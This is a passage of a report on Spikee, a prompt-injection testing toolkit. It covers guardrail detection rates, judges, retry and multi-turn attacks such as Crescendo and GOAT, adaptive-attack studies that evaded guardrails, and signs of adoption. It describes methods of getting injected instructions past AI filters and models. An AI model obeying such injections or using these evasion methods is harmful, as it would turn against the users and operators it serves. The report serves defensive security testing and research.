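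The detector, later renamed PIGuard, did less well in other tests. In Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, it had a precision of 0.79 and an F1 score of 0.86 on a set of emails with injections, which implies that it caught about 94% of them. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) tested PIGuard and three other open guardrails on attacks that an agent stores in one session and acts on in a later one. The four guardrails detected 0% to 14.8% of these attacks when they arrived and 0.4% to 36.2% when they resurfaced. Filters that examine one interaction at a time seem badly suited to such attacks.

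The original PromptGuard's results show how much false-positive rates can depend on the choice of benign text. Using its injection score, it flagged a third of Reversec's 30 documents. When Jia and colleagues tested it on clean texts from two benchmarks, it flagged 89% and 84% of them. It missed no attacks in their tests, but that is expected of a filter that flags nearly everything. In *pikit*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three simple offline detectors and reported that they raised no false alarms but had low recall.

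False alarms can sharply reduce how many tasks an agent completes, because one blocked message can stop a whole task. In the *SPILLWAY* experiments, an agent running on GPT-4o mini completed 76% of its Slack tasks when nobody was attacking it. Adding an injection detector cut that to 24%. On banking tasks, the completion rate fell only from 56% to 50%.

All these figures are for attackers who don't try to evade the filter. In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) did try, and they evaded six guardrails, including Azure Prompt Shields and PromptGuard, with success rates of up to 100%.

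### Topical guardrails

Some guardrails block certain topics instead of attacks. A bank might want its chatbot to explain how accounts work without recommending investments. Spikee has a sample seed folder for this case. According to the README for Reversec's version 0.2.2, the folder contains both harmless prompts and prompts that try to get investment advice. The tester runs the two groups separately, and Spikee combines the results to calculate precision, recall, F1 and accuracy.

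These tests need the application's system message because the guardrail uses it to determine what is on topic. A request for share tips is off topic for the bank's chatbot but normal for a stockbroker's. Each company therefore has to write its own harmless and forbidden prompts, with the sample folder only as a starting point.

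## From version 0.1 to 0.9.4: what changed and who uses it

The early 2025 benchmarks used Spikee in its first form, which sent a fixed list of attacks and checked every response in the same way. That first release appeared on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, on 27 January 2025. Another 22 releases followed, up to version 0.7.2 on 8 April 2026. Version 0.9.4 came later.

| Version | Release date | New since the previous row |
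|---|---|---|
| 0.1.0 | 27 January 2025 | Fixed datasets, one success criterion per run |
| 0.2.1 | 6 May 2025 | A judge for each entry, dynamic attacks, false-positive analysis |
| 0.4.1 | 20 September 2025 | User input as the default format |
| 0.5.0 | 16 December 2025 | Modules written as classes |
| 0.6.0 | 26 January 2026 | Multi-turn attacks, January 2026 dataset |
| 0.9.4 | After 8 April 2026 | Chained plugins, web interface, fewer dependencies |

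### A judge for each entry

In version 0.1, the tester chose one success criterion for the whole run. According to Reversec's README for that version, the criterion could be a canary (a fixed string to search for in the output) or a true-or-false answer from a guardrail. This was enough while all the attacks aimed at results such as a script or an image link. It didn't work for a run that also included requests for bomb recipes, because a recipe contains no fixed string.

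Version 0.2 moved the choice into the dataset, where each entry now contains the name of a judge and an argument for it, such as the canary. The README for version 0.2.2 of Reversec's toolkit lists new seed folders for harmful content and for attempts to extract the system message. Another new folder has 67 jailbreak prompts, selected to avoid overlap with the training data of popular jailbreak classifiers. This is useful for testing guardrails because a classifier trained on the test prompts will look better than it is.

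Basic judges search the response for a string or pattern. LLM judges give the response to another language model with a plain-language criterion, such as whether the text is harmful. Before Spikee, scanners tended to favour one of these approaches. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) describes Garak as relying on string matching, and PyRIT and Giskard as relying on language models.

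String matching can count a quotation of the hostile email as a success, as in the webmail example. It can also miss a real success if the model obeys the instruction but adds a space to the canary or encodes the link differently.

An LLM judge can recognise a harmful answer in any wording, but it can also misjudge one. Testers choose the judge model, and different models may reach different verdicts, so two success rates may differ only because the judges did. The response may also contain text from the attacker that could sway the judge, a risk Capitella also fears with language models used as filters. Each verdict requires another model call, which may send a client's data to another provider, whereas a basic judge runs on the tester's own computer.

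String matching still seems better for stolen data and scripts, provided that someone reads the responses it marks as successful. There is little alternative to an LLM judge for harmful content. PyRIT includes a way to evaluate its LLM evaluator, and a Spikee user can do much the same by labelling a sample of responses by hand and comparing those labels with the judge's.

Version 0.2 also defined a guardrail's answer so that "True" now means the attack got past the guardrail and "False" means the guardrail blocked it. Reversec warned that this might reverse the logic of older target modules. If a tester reused an old module that returned "True" for blocked text, a guardrail that stopped 90% of attacks would appear to let 90% through.

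### Trying again after a failure

A single attempt is a poor test of what an attacker who can keep trying could do. With a dynamic attack, Spikee first sends the original entry, once by default. If that fails, the attack module sends variations one at a time until the judge finds a success or the module reaches its limit, which was 100 variations by default in version 0.2. For the 41 emails that failed in the webmail test, that would allow up to 4,100 more requests, so a tester working on a client's live system would probably set a lower limit.

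The `best_of_n` module makes random changes to the payload. Other modules use a language model to rewrite the attack or break its request into smaller parts.

Suppose that each variation has an independent 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

With five tries it is about 10%, and with the default of 100 it is about 87%. The application is equally vulnerable in all three cases, so an attack success rate means little without the number of tries. Spikee's analysis reports the success rate of the original entries separately from the overall rate. Testers should give both figures and the maximum number of tries.

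Spikee's reported success rate also depends on how it counts attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding. As a plugin set to 50 variants, `best_of_n` creates 50 separate dataset entries, and the success rate averages 2%. As a dynamic attack, it makes up to 50 attempts on a single entry, which then has a 64% chance of counting as a success. Both figures describe the same application, but the second is closer to what a persistent attacker can achieve.

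Real variations aren't fully independent. If the 2% average came from a few payloads that always work and many that never do, 50 tries would be no better than one. The calculation is most useful when success depends largely on chance, as when a model gives different answers to nearly identical emails.

Errors by the judge also add up, because the attack stops at the first response that the judge marks as successful. If an application resists every attack but the judge wrongly reports success for 1% of responses, about 40% of entries will appear to succeed within 50 tries, assuming the errors are independent. A judge good enough for a single pass may therefore be useless for a long dynamic attack.

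### Suspending users who keep trying

The arithmetic also explains why the security canvas from Capitella's team recommends suspending users who repeatedly trigger the filters. In the example above, suspending an attacker after five tries would cut the chance of success from 64% to 10% without making the model more resistant. But the application has to notice the failed attempts. An attacker with ten accounts could still make all 50 tries, so suspension works best where new accounts are hard to get.

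It works better for a chatbot than for the mail summariser. In the webmail attack, an outside sender writes the hostile text, and the person who asks for the summary is the victim. A simple rule that suspended whoever triggered the filter would lock the victim out. The mail service would have to block the sender instead, and an attacker can easily get another address.

### From single prompts to conversations

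Version 0.4.1 of Reversec's Spikee made user input the default format, which removed an easy mistake. In version 0.3.1, a tester who forgot to change the format for a mail application would have sent it an email containing Spikee's request for a summary, and the application would have wrapped its own request around that. Now anyone testing a bare model has to ask for the full prompt, and old scripts that relied on the previous default will produce a different dataset.

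The webmail target was a single function, but from version 0.5.0, modules (targets, plugins, attacks and judges) are classes, which keep functions together with the data they need. According to Reversec's README for version 0.5.2, function-based modules still run but will be deprecated in version 1.0.0. Classes are convenient for modules that have to remember earlier messages, and Spikee had multi-turn attacks six weeks later.

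In a multi-turn attack, the attacker spreads the attempt over several messages. The README for version 0.6.0 of Reversec's Spikee toolkit lists Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the forbidden request. By version 0.9.4, Spikee also had GOAT, which uses a language model to write each attack message based on the target's previous reply. These attacks need a target that can keep a conversation going. They suit chatbots, which might refuse a blunt request but answer the fifth in a series of innocent-looking ones. They are less relevant to an application that turns each email into a single summary.

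Other changes save the tester work. Reversec Labs' documentation for version 0.9.4 describes a web interface for generating datasets, running tests and exploring results. It also explains why Spikee replaced LangChain, a large framework for building LLM applications, with the smaller any-llm. The basic installation now supports only services compatible with OpenAI's interface, and users add packages for other providers. This should help consultants installing the toolkit on a restricted machine.

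Testers can also save the successful attacks from one run as a new dataset. This is useful for checking a fix, but it can make the fix look better than it is. If every email in the webmail test had the same 32% chance of succeeding each time it was sent, resending the 19 successful ones would produce only about six successes, even if nobody had changed the application. The developers might credit their fix for the drop of two thirds. Resending all 60 emails avoids this bias.

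### Attackers who adapt

Capitella's warning that a low success rate doesn't show that an application is secure still applies to the later versions, though they test more than a fixed list. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) defines static attacks as fixed templates that use no feedback from the defence. Adaptive attacks revise the injection based on what happens. Spikee's ordinary dataset is static in this sense. `best_of_n` is iterative but hardly adaptive, because it uses the response only to decide whether to stop. GOAT is adaptive, and testers can write other adaptive modules.

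In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) argue for a stricter standard of testing, in which attackers adapt their strategy to the particular defence and spend considerable resources on it. Their team tuned several methods, including reinforcement learning, random search and human-guided exploration, against 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Running Spikee's built-in attacks for an afternoon doesn't meet this standard.

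Adaptive attacks can succeed much more often than static ones, even with less effort. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports that on the small model Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, which caught every attack in Reversec's guardrail test under the name InjecGuard, was among the paper's best defences against static attacks, but adaptive attacks on that group succeeded up to 50% of the time.

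Newer models are still vulnerable, and the attacker's budget still matters. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), resisted 87% of attacks devised by the same model when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the maximum budget. The attacker also had a database of strategies that it updated as it went, and lessons from earlier examples helped it with later ones. Assuming that every try is independent would understate the danger from an attacker who learns like this.

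The sender of a hostile email can't see the victim's summary, but could first open an account with the same mail service and practise there, reading every summary. This would be harder with a private company application, where the attacker might learn only whether an image request had arrived.

Even without adaptation, a test with no successful attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. If 50 independent variations of a payload all fail, each try's chance of success could still be nearly 6%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, another 50 tries would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

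One clear advantage of fixed datasets is that other people can repeat the test. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* notes that earlier adaptive attacks were hard to compare because they lacked reproducible implementations. So a sensible plan might be to run Spikee's fixed attacks after every change to an application, and to have skilled people attack it less often but with a larger budget. A high success rate in the fixed test is reason enough to fix the application, whatever else an adaptive attacker might find.

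### Who uses Spikee

The best evidence of use comes from Reversec itself. 44CON's abstract for Capitella's 2025 talk describes a method based on two years of testing companies' LLM applications. The consultants plausibly use their own tool, since it has features that paid assessments would need, such as Burp Suite export, rate limits and the ability to resume an interrupted run. But the abstract doesn't give the number of assessments or compare the results with another tool's, so it can't show how much Spikee adds to a skilled tester's work.

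Reversec released seven versions between 20 September and 9 October 2025, and three more on 16 December. This pace suggests that the developers are finding and fixing problems quickly, though it doesn't show who reported them. Capitella's address is listed as the author's on all 23 releases that PyPI dates.

Besides 44CON, Capitella has spoken at BSidesLuxembourg and at OWASP's conference in Vienna. OWASP's biography of him describes Spikee as a tool for practical testing of LLM applications. In October 2025 he was a guest on Practical AI's *Dealing with increasingly complicated agents* (2025), which covered the toolkit, penetration tests and ways of designing safer agents. The show notes credit Spikee with "helping red teams probe AI systems", but they summarise an interview with its creator. These invitations show that security professionals are interested in the subject and in Capitella's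 experience, but not how many listeners installed the toolkit.

There is little independent evidence of Spikee's use. In Mindstone's recording *Practical LLM Security*, an outside presenter walks through the project's website, jailbreak demonstration and benchmark table. The presenter calls the toolkit practical but doesn't test a system with it, and says that running it locally is much more technical. The recording shows some outside interest, though the technical work of running Spikee locally may be a barrier to wider use.

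Academic researchers seem to prefer other tools. Both of the 2026 papers on adaptive attacks used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with tools while reading text that may contain injections. It measures how well an agent does its job and how often attacks succeed, and a paper proposing a defence needs both. Spikee is built for consultants testing a particular application, and their reports usually stay confidential, so a lack of academic papers wouldn't mean that consultants ignore it.

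The project has invited outside contributions since version 0.1, when its wish list included a Burp Suite extension and attacks in less common languages. It now also has contribution rules and a Discord server. None of this shows how much code outsiders have written. Download counts wouldn't reliably show how widely Spikee is used either, because automated systems also download packages, often repeatedly. A company's account of a weakness its own staff found with Spikee would be much better evidence of adoption.
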